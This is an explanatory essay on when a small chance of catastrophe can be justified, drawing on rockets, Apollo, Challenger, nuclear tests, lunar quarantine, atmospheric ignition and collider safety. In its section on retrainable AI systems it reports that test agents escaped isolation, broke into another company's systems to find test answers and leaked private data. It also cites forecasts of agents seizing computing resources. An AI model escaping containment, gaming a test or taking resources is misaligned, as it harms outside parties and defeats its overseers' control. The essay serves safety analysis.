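# Accepting a small chance of catastrophe in technology development: when contained failure or urgency can justify it

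## The decision and the ideas it depends on

Some technology programmes go ahead despite a small chance of catastrophe. The physicists behind the first atomic test in 1945 had to consider whether the explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and people have since asked similar questions about particle colliders, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence. A catastrophe here means harm too great for society to readily absorb, such as mass death or the loss of human control over events. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Whoever runs such a programme has to decide whether the benefit justifies taking that chance, now or later.

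Whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe depends on more than the size of the chance. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and not if the same benefits are available with less risk. The decision is therefore always a comparison between options, including doing nothing, which has drawbacks and dangers of its own.

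People who argue for proceeding usually say either that the worst failure would be small or that waiting would do too much harm. Both can be good reasons, but some arguments use the same language without justifying the decision to proceed.

### Two meanings of "low stakes"

"Low stakes" can mean that there is little to lose or little to gain. A card game for pennies is low-stakes in both senses, which may be why the difference is easy to miss.

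A failure is contained if its worst result is local, noticed in time and recoverable, so little can be lost. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a more exact version of this idea in *Low stakes alignment*, for an AI system that makes a long series of decisions. The stakes are low if no small number of those decisions matters much, because the people in charge can collect new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. If ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, and k is roughly the number of decisions the system makes before retraining corrects it, then ρk is the damage the system can do in that time. The stakes are low when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

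The same two quantities apply outside AI. In a drug trial, ρ is the worst harm to one patient and k is the number of patients who receive the drug before the first results come back. A trial can fail the test if either is too large. A mild side effect adds up to serious harm if doctors give the drug to a million people before checking on any of them, and close monitoring is not enough if a single dose can start an epidemic.

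Christiano warns that even if every individual decision is low-stakes, the world may still deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people understand. Containment therefore requires someone to track the cumulative effect of decisions as well as the effect of each one.

A small benefit counts against accepting a chance of catastrophe, so a developer who defends a dangerous project as only a novelty has given a reason to stop it. Suppose success is worth B, catastrophe would do harm L, and the chance of catastrophe is p. On a simple weighing, the programme is worthwhile only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that p must be below B/(B + L). If L is a million units, p must be below about 1 in 1,000 when success is worth a thousand units, and below about 1 in a million when success is worth one unit. If the failure is contained so that L is only a thousand units, and success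 is also worth a thousand, the limit rises to one half.

B/(B + L) is only a break-even point. An acceptable-risk level is the probability of a given harm above which a programme may not proceed, and it can be much lower than the break-even point.

### Urgency and deadlines

Urgency means that each month of delay causes serious loss. This loss is the harm people suffer, or the benefit they miss, because a programme starts or finishes later.

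The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an argument of this kind about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. On this argument, every launch date carries some risk, because waiting reduces the danger from the AI but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

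About five million people die each month, or 170,000 a day, but a month's delay adds only the deaths that the programme would have prevented. If it would have prevented one in ten, the delay leads to about half a million deaths. The figure also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's paper uses a person-affecting view, a moral standard that counts only people who already exist. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future, very long delays can be preferable if they lower the chance of existential catastrophe.

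Haste can feel like urgency to people inside a programme. A minister wants the launch in time for an anniversary, or the budget runs out in March, and the engineers are under real pressure even though a month's delay would hurt nobody outside the programme. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would get worse if the date moved by a month, for whom, and by how much. If the only effect would be a missed date, the work isn't urgent.

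Some deadlines do matter, but even these differ from a cost of delay. The economist Li Gan separates the two in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The deadline limits how late any milestone may arrive, and is set at twelve months to represent the leading developer's lead over a rival. The cost of delay is the value of the services that customers go without. One policy that meets the deadline gives up 13 percent of the value of five years' services. This cost usually accumulates gradually, whereas missing a deadline can cause a sudden loss. An eleven-month delay would meet the deadline, though customers would still lose some services. With a thirteen-month delay they would lose only a little more, but the developer might lose its lead.

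### Expected deaths, and the limits of multiplication

The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. An event's expected deaths, for example, are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), analysts began to call this kind of product "risk" with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 American report on nuclear power, and this is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

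The probability of a disaster is of very little use to a decision-maker who doesn't know how much harm the disaster would do. A rocket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing its crew of three has 0.003 expected deaths. A programme with the same chance of killing all eight billion people alive has eight million. To match the rocket's figure, the programme's operators would have to cut the chance of disaster to about 1 in 2.7 trillion.

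Multiplying probability by harm is good at exposing that sort of mistake, but many people think it is not enough, even for disasters much smaller than extinction. Take a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must choose the second risk. Preferring the first is a common form of caution about large disasters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ban on that preference among the main criticisms of the method. Kaplan and Garrick make a related objection, that the product treats a rare, enormous accident and a frequent, minor one as the same whenever the numbers match. They would keep the whole curve, which shows the chance of damage at or above each size.

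Defenders of multiplying probability by severity can reply that severity need not be a count of deaths. If fifty deaths at once are more than fifty times as bad as one, the analyst can assign them a severity to match and still multiply. This preserves the method, but the dispute is then about how much weight to give such losses, which multiplication can't help settle.

The method is even harder to justify when losses are irreversible. An average is a natural guide to a gamble that people repeat many times, because the actual loss per gamble then tends to settle near it, but nobody can gamble again after human extinction. The programme in the example has eight million expected deaths, yet it will kill either no one or everyone. The figure also leaves out all the people who would have lived later, which matters a great deal on the impersonal view and not at all on the person-affecting one.

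Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way. In *Irreversibility* (2010), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates two more useful meanings. One concerns the flexibility that a precaution preserves for an uncertain future, and the other concerns the loss of something distinctive, even unique. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) uses the first meaning to argue that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. For catastrophic harm, Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst case.

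Economists call part of that option's value quasi-option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose a programme yields 10 units of benefit if it proves harmless and does 100 units of harm if it doesn't, and the chance of harm is 5 percent. Starting today has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so starting is better than never starting. But suppose a year's study would reveal for certain whether the programme is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 9. The programme would then be cancelled if it were harmful, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0, or 8.55.

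Either of two changes to the case would alter the verdict. If the operators could shut the programme down at the first sign of trouble and lose only 2 units, starting today would be worth 9.4, and waiting would be a mistake. If nobody learned anything from the year's study, waiting would be worth only 3.55. Irreversibility is a reason to delay when people will learn something by waiting. Every figure here still comes from multiplying probabilities by values, so that method is not at fault. The error was to compare starting now only with never starting, and to leave out the option of starting later.

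### Danger that builds up over time

A probability also needs a stated period. "One in a thousand" might be the chance per flight, per year or for the whole life of a programme. The difference is large, because someone who takes a 1 in 1,000 gamble a thousand times has about a 63 percent chance of losing at least once.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is 1 − e^(−H). Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting for a year, which makes H 0.12 and the probability about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in March leaves no separate catastrophe to count in June. The formula assumes that in each short interval the probability of having survived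 so far shrinks in proportion to the hazard rate, which makes the probability of surviving the whole period e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is close to H when H is small, but falls further below it as H grows. For example, a cumulative hazard of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability.

Over long periods, the direction of the hazard rate matters more than its starting level. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that if the rate stays constant at any level above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, because the total hazard H grows without limit. Long-term survival is possible only if the rate falls fast enough for H to stay finite. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year but halves every ten years, the chance is about 13 percent over all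 future time.

Whether waiting adds to the danger depends on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up with the time spent in a situation. Step risk comes from making a particular advance, however long that takes. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of state risk. Without any means of deflecting them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Bostrom describes a patient with severe heart disease who faces both kinds of risk. The small chance of dying on each day without an operation is a state risk. The operation would end that daily danger, but it carries a step risk, a much larger chance of dying during the surgery.

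Many programmes carry both state risk and step risk. In Gan's model of AI development, having a model of a given capability in the world creates state risk, and training a stronger one creates step risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk but doesn't change the step risk. A pause stops the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk continues. If an advance carries a step hazard of 0.05 and the surrounding situation carries a state hazard of 0.001 a month, completing the advance in one year gives a total hazard of 0.062 and a 6.0 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking three years gives 0.086 and 8.2 percent. The slower programme is more dangerous unless somebody uses the extra two years to make the step safer.

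State risk is also why technological stagnation may not be safe. Nature contributes little of this risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural risk of human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. Existing technology may contribute much more. The 2025 version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticises studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe, since progress can also bring forward remedies for existing dangers. The argument works best when dangers and remedies advance together. The 2024 version shows that if safety measures improve on their own timetable, faster progress elsewhere can outpace them and reduce the chance of survival to zero.

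### The questions in order

Severity comes first in the decision, because a contained failure makes most of the later questions easier and an existential one makes all of them harder. Someone deciding on a programme then has to ask:

1. How bad could the worst failure be, and would it stay contained?
2. How likely is it, and how likely is the estimate to be wrong?
3. What level of risk would be acceptable for a harm of that size?
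4. What does delay cost, and who pays?
5. What would waiting buy?
6. Would a rival go ahead anyway, and does that change the answer?
7. Who may accept the risk on behalf of the people who would bear it?

Most of the experience with these questions comes from bombs, rockets, colliders, biology and medicine. General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, may differ from all of these in important ways, so an eighth question is whether comparisons with them apply to AI. That question has to be answered before anyone can use the comparisons to judge the choices AI developers made in 2026.

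## Finding out whether the worst failure can be contained

Engineers may be right to fly a rocket until it breaks, because a real flight can expose faults that the makers of a computer model did not think of. If a fault destroys one flight in ten, twenty flights have about an 88 percent chance of revealing it, and the engineers can then fix it before anyone rides in the rocket. A team that refused to fly until analysis had ruled out failure could spend years and still miss the fault.

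This is the best case for accepting frequent and even spectacular failure, but it holds only if the failure is contained and the people who might get hurt have agreed to the test. A contained failure is local, noticed in time and recoverable. Consent doesn't reduce the harm, but a test pilot can accept a danger that nobody may impose on a passer-by.

The argument for testing to failure works only for faults that show up often. A fault that destroys one flight in a thousand has a 2 percent chance of appearing in twenty test flights, so these tests are a poor way to show that a rare disaster won't happen.

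### Starship and the people beneath it

SpaceX develops Starship, the largest rocket in the world, by flying prototypes and losing some of them. It launched fifteen between April 2023 and November 2026, none with people aboard, and five of the flights failed. On the fifteenth, SpaceX planned to catch both stages of the rocket in the arms of the launch tower. *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the company called off the booster's catch over safety concerns and sent it down offshore. SpaceX chose to lose the booster, which exploded, rather than risk the pad. *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (PBS News, 2026) describes how the tower caught the upper stage for the first time a day later.

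American law requires launch companies to keep the damage local. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public on the ground to 0.0001 per launch. It also limits any one person's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million. Companies must mark out hazard areas for aircraft so that the chance of dangerous debris hitting a plane is also no more than 1 in a million.

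All of these limits combine the chance of an accident with its effects, so a very reliable rocket could meet them and still be capable of a terrible accident. Another rule therefore deals with severity. A company can satisfy it by showing that any foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties, which is close to what containment means here. It can also use a system that aborts the flight, or demonstrate that the rocket is reliable enough, although reliability only makes an accident less likely and does not contain it.

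The same regulations have a stricter category, physical containment. The rocket must not carry enough energy for its hazards to reach beyond a set area, and the company must clear that area of people. This protects the public whatever goes wrong with the rocket. A rocket that can reach orbit has far too much energy to qualify, so its operator relies on the abort system to destroy it before it strays. That system has to work quickly, but on Starship's first flight the rocket stayed in one piece for 40 seconds after the system fired.

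The seventh flight, in January 2025, shows how far the damage can spread. The upper stage exploded near busy air routes over the Caribbean. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that a Delta airliner and 20 other planes appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone, and that the airspace stayed closed for 86 minutes. One plane with 283 passengers ran low on fuel and crossed the debris zone to reach an airport. Debris hit no aircraft. According to the American newsroom ProPublica, residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands found pieces of rocket on beaches and roads, and the accident damaged a car.

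Pilots needed a warning within minutes of the explosion, while SpaceX's engineers had weeks to study the failure. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, SpaceX did not immediately report the explosion on the official hotline, and the no-fly zones took four minutes to come into force. At least two aircraft then flew so close together that a controller had to intervene. The later search for debris also relied partly on luck. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) describes how SpaceX used videos from tourists and cruise passengers to count and track the pieces.

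The programme itself recovered easily. Under the regulations, a company must deal with any anomaly that affects public safety before it flies again. The twelfth flight, in May 2026, ended with the booster hitting the sea at high speed. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) records that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, grounded the rocket although it had no reports of injury or damage to the public. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reports that the agency closed its review 52 days after the flight. But a quick return to flight does not prove that the engineers have solved the problem. After the explosion over the Caribbean, the next Starship flew seven weeks later and also blew up there.

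Starship falls furthest short on consent. SpaceX's staff and investors chose to take part, but Vogell and colleagues call the pilots and passengers "unwitting participants" in the test. The world's largest pilots' union warned the FAA of a high potential for debris to bring down an aircraft, ProPublica reports. From May 2025 the FAA closed more airspace before launches instead of clearing it after an explosion. This is an improvement because it moves people out of the way before anything goes wrong, and the drawback is mostly delayed flights. An uncrewed rocket over an empty ocean comes very close to meeting all the conditions, and Starship can get closer to that case if its operators and regulators keep aircraft out of areas where debris could fall.

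### Crewed flight and the drift of tolerance

Astronauts volunteer, and few people understand the danger better, so a crewed programme can have the consent of those it is most likely to kill. Their deaths would still be irreversible. Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon, accepted that risk. The lunar module had only one engine for leaving the surface, and if it had failed to fire, the two astronauts on the Moon would have died there.

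NASA reduced the danger by testing in stages. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay that presents Apollo as a model for AI developers, describes how crews tested the command module in Earth orbit, flew around the Moon, tested the lunar module, and then rehearsed everything except the landing. The essay adds that NASA skipped no step, which simplifies the history. NASA brought forward the flight around the Moon because the lunar module was late, and launched the crew on a Saturn V, a type of rocket that had suffered engine failures on its previous, uncrewed flight. The programme was careful, but it also took large chances to meet its deadline.

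The Apollo programme's worst accident happened on the ground. In January 1967 a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Managers had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket carried no fuel, and they overlooked the danger of the oxygen in the cabin. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.

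NASA then stopped crewed flights for twenty months. Its engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. Going to the Moon remained dangerous, but the redesign removed a risk the mission had never needed to take. That kind of risk is the easiest to justify removing, even under pressure from a rival. The essay contrasts this with a Soviet programme that carried on after its failures, although the Soviet Union also stopped crewed flights for about eighteen months after a cosmonaut died in April 1967.

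Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, NASA had come to tolerate damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals that closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the seals, but engineers found erosion after several flights. Because the shuttles had come back safely, managers gradually reclassified the erosion from an anomaly to an acceptable risk. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

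At one stage NASA reasoned that a seal eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, pointed out that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the engineers did not understand what was happening. The earlier flights provided some evidence of safety, but only for the conditions in which they flew. Challenger launched on a much colder morning than any shuttle before it, after managers had overruled engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died. Nobody had told them about the trouble with the seals, so they had not accepted that risk when they agreed to fly.

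### Barriers weaker than they looked

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15. They had misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. They knew that lithium-6, about 40 percent of the lithium, would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, but they assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do almost nothing. The fast neutrons in the explosion broke lithium-7 apart too, producing more tritium and releasing more neutrons. The extra tritium increased the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium.

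The test site was remote, and the task force had declared a danger zone around it. The larger explosion lifted more radioactive coral, and the wind carried it east over inhabited islands. A weather briefing the night before had shown the winds becoming less favourable. The people of Rongelap Atoll lived in the fallout for about two days before the Navy evacuated them, and many later developed thyroid disease. Fallout also sickened the 23 crew of the Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon No. 5, which had been outside the danger zone. One of them died that September. The Rongelap islanders went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the contamination.

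None of these people had agreed to the test, and the harm was neither local nor fully recoverable. The planners' main mistake was to base the barrier on the prediction that the test was meant to check. Even the strict American rule on physical containment would not have helped, because it depends on whether a vehicle has enough energy to do damage beyond a set area, and the designers had got the bomb's energy wrong. The planners could have asked how far the fallout would spread if the bomb were three times as powerful as expected and the wind turned towards the nearest people.

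The quarantine that followed the first Moon landings turned out to have nothing to contain. Most scientists thought life on the Moon very unlikely, but they could not rule it out, and an organism that spread on Earth might have been impossible to eradicate. After Apollo 11 in July 1969, NASA isolated the astronauts until 21 days after they left the Moon. They travelled in a sealed trailer to a laboratory in Houston, where technicians handled the lunar rock in sealed cabinets and exposed mice, quail, plants and other organisms to lunar dust.

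Before any of this began, a recovery swimmer had opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific. NASA had considered lifting the closed capsule onto the ship with the crew inside, but judged that too risky for them. The astronauts put on isolation suits and the swimmers scrubbed the capsule with disinfectant, but the cabin air, and any dust in it, had already mixed with the air outside. Michael Collins, one of the three astronauts, later made fun of the arrangement for this reason. The laboratory leaked too. The historian Dagomar Degroot, who studied NASA's records, found faults in the cabinets and reported that 24 workers had been exposed to lunar material and had to join the quarantine.

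An organism that escapes this kind of quarantine at any stage cannot be recaptured, so every stage has to hold. If each of five stages has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 percent. The 21 days would also have missed any infection that took longer to show itself, or one that harmed crops or sea life but left the astronauts healthy. NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14, having found no sign of life. The landings can still be defended on the ground that lunar microbes were extremely unlikely, but the quarantine could not be relied on to contain them, because it was breached on the first day.

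### AI systems that developers can retrain

AI developers also learn from failure, by letting a system make mistakes and training it on them. *Low stakes alignment* describes a setting where this is enough because no single mistake does much harm. Developers don't have to foresee every difficult case. The system may perform badly for a while when it meets something unfamiliar, but retraining restores its performance.

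Christiano also states the argument mathematically, with ρ again the most harm one decision can do and k the number of decisions before retraining catches up. Over T decisions, the system's total shortfall, compared with an AI that always acts as intended, should grow no faster than ρk√T. Ignoring a constant factor, this limit is 100ρk over 10,000 decisions and 1,000ρk over a million, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls from 0.01ρk to 0.001ρk. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for convex problems, in which a learner that keeps making small improvements always reaches the best answer. Training neural networks, the basis of modern AI, is not a convex problem, and Christiano relies on informal arguments and experiments to expect something similar from them. The argument also depends on the trainers being able to tell a good decision from a bad one.

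The low-stakes setting stops applying once an AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources from people. A single decision could then do unlimited harm, or remove the means of correcting the next one. Christiano treats such catastrophes as the other half of the problem and offers the low-stakes setting as a starting point for researchers. A developer who uses it to defend a real system has to show that the system cannot quickly corrupt its training or seize resources, or that something will stop it first.

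A test at OpenAI, a leading AI developer, showed in July 2026 how hard that can be. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards to show what they could do, and that OpenAI relied on isolating them from the internet. Agents, meaning copies of the models that take actions on computers, got past the isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that OpenAI later found more outside organisations affected than it had first reported.

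The test's difficulty made the isolation harder to maintain. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. When agents couldn't find a legitimate solution, some kept trying riskier methods. A test meant to find the limits of a system's abilities is likely to make the system harder to contain in this way.

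The financial damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, but the failure was not contained, because it reached companies that had not agreed to take part. The agents took a limited amount of private data and copied some of it to a public page, and nobody can be sure of recalling data once it has been public. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. It published a warning on 16 July without knowing which model was behind the attack, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained access to the internet. Christiano's k has to include the time developers take to notice a problem as well as the time to retrain the model, and nobody at OpenAI was correcting anything during those eleven days.

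### Signs that an activity is not contained

People rarely learn that a barrier is inadequate from a single dramatic breach. The signs are usually smaller, and someone inside the programme can often see them:

- Outsiders find the damage first. An operator who learns of a failure from its victims cannot claim that it would have noticed a worse one in time.
- The operator repairs a breach and carries on without finding out how far it went. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know what this meant. They closed some of the routes, unintentionally wiped the message board, and restarted the tests within days.
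- The barrier would fail if one prediction were wrong by a factor of two or three, and nobody has planned for that.
- Staff make exceptions when the barrier gets in the way of something they care about more, such as a crew's comfort or a launch date.
- People count the faults they have survived as proof that there is room for more.
- The activity grows while the barrier stays the same. Vogell and Philip report plans for up to 76 Starship launches a year, and in early 2026 SpaceX asked to fly over land in Florida and Mexico. A safety record from five launches a year over water is weak support for that.

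Growth matters most for AI, because AI systems keep getting better at breaking out of containment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The essay suggests that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It gives no calculation for that forecast, and the timing could easily be wrong. But the isolation had already failed in July, and the damage stayed small in large part because the agents were not yet capable of more. A developer cannot count on the same limit when it tests a stronger model.

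## Estimating the chance of catastrophe and the chance that the estimate is wrong

If nobody can be sure of containing the worst failure, the decision depends on how likely that failure is. A rocket company can estimate its failure rate from past crashes, but no experiment has ever ended the world, so the estimate has to come from calculation, from natural events that resemble the experiment, or from expert judgement. Physicists have used calculation for nuclear bombs and natural events for particle colliders, and both gave reassuring answers. How much to trust those answers depends on the chance that the reasoning contains a mistake.

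### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that it could ignite the atmosphere through nuclear fusion. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei release energy when they fuse. But nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires extremely hot air. If a bomb made the air hot enough for nitrogen to fuse, and the fusion heated the air around it, the reaction might spread around the planet.

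Fusion in air, like a fire, dies out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. At the temperatures of fusion, electrons separate from their nuclei and give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the radiation carries energy away without heating the next layer of air.

In an August 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy gained from nitrogen fusion with the energy lost. The gain depends on the number of nitrogen nuclei, how often they fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. To find the loss, the physicists had to calculate how hot the electrons would become, since collisions with nuclei heat them and radiation cools them. The safety factor is the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction cannot sustain itself.

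Where a quantity was uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely to matter, and that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei led to fusion. Later measurements suggest that fewer than half of these collisions do.

Even on these assumptions, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report's summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The losses were thousands of times the gains at lower temperatures, but this safety factor fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. The physicists called this the only disquieting feature of their result. If the true gains had been more than 60 percent above their estimate, the gains would have exceeded the losses.

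The calculation also covered how much air a bomb would have to heat. Fusing nitrogen releases fast helium nuclei, which travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy. If the ball of hot air had a smaller radius than that, they would escape with the energy the reaction needed. Heating a ball of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb fuel, even if all the energy went into the air. The physicists expected at most 1 percent to be available. The bomb in the first test, in July 1945, fissioned about one kilogram, so it was too small by a factor of more than 100 million. No plausible mistake about nitrogen could make up that difference, so the small safety factor matters less than it first seems.

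A huge hydrogen bomb might come closer, because less of its energy escapes as radiation. But radiation leaving a large ball of hot air would collide with electrons and take more energy from them. The physicists expected this to stop the reaction within a few hundred metres. They added that even a reaction of that size might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

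The report dates from 1946, a year after the first test in July 1945, so it can't show exactly what the scientists knew when they exploded the bomb. They may not have had its figure of 1.6, but they had studied the question. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview for Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Teller had brought the worry to other physicists and that Konopinski's calculations at Los Alamos had put it to rest. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but historians do not know whether its argument matched the later one. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the danger had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason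 to exaggerate the contrast.

LA-602 ends less confidently than it begins. The physicists could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they wrote that the complexity of their argument and its weak experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did some of that work in 1979 and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They found that igniting the oceans would require enriching them twentyfold in deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and then setting off a 20-million-megaton explosion.

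Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find nothing in LA-602 from which to derive a probability of ignition, including the three in a million that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly treated as the limit. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Bethe denied that probability was involved at all and called ignition "simply impossible". But the calculation can show this only if it is correct. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised this problem in 1946, before an underwater bomb test, when he warned that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what may happen far into new territory. The designers of Castle Bravo later made this kind of mistake, but they were trying to predict the bomb's power accurately, whereas LA-602 exaggerated each uncertain danger. That is a good reason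 to trust the ignition result more, though it gives no protection against a danger that nobody thought of.

### What cosmic rays reveal about colliders

In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, press reports spread the fear that smashing gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. Another was that it might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

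The danger physicists examined most closely was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, and might go on absorbing nuclei until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues wrote that for this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm and be negatively charged in their stable form, and a collision would have to produce one. They thought each of these conditions unlikely, especially the last, because the collisions are far too hot for a strangelet to form easily.

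Besides theory, the physicists relied on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions on the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares these with collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at CERN, near Geneva. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors, so the equivalent of the whole LHC programme has already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about 10³¹ times across the visible universe.

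These counts can set an upper limit on the risk. If N similar collisions have happened harmlessly, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much more than 1/N, so the limit for a machine that makes M collisions is about M/N. Jaffe and colleagues applied this to vacuum decay. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and RHIC would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, which makes gold-on-gold collisions about 10¹⁰ times rarer than iron-on-iron collisions and raises the limit for them to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

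Strangelets are harder to rule out, because a cosmic ray usually hits something that is standing still. Whatever it creates flies on at great speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it could settle. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. The limit then depended on which lunar collisions they counted as similar to RHIC's:

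| Collisions on the Moon | Number so far | Upper limit on the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy than RHIC | 10²⁸ | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, at lower energy than RHIC | 10²³ | 1 in 500,000 |
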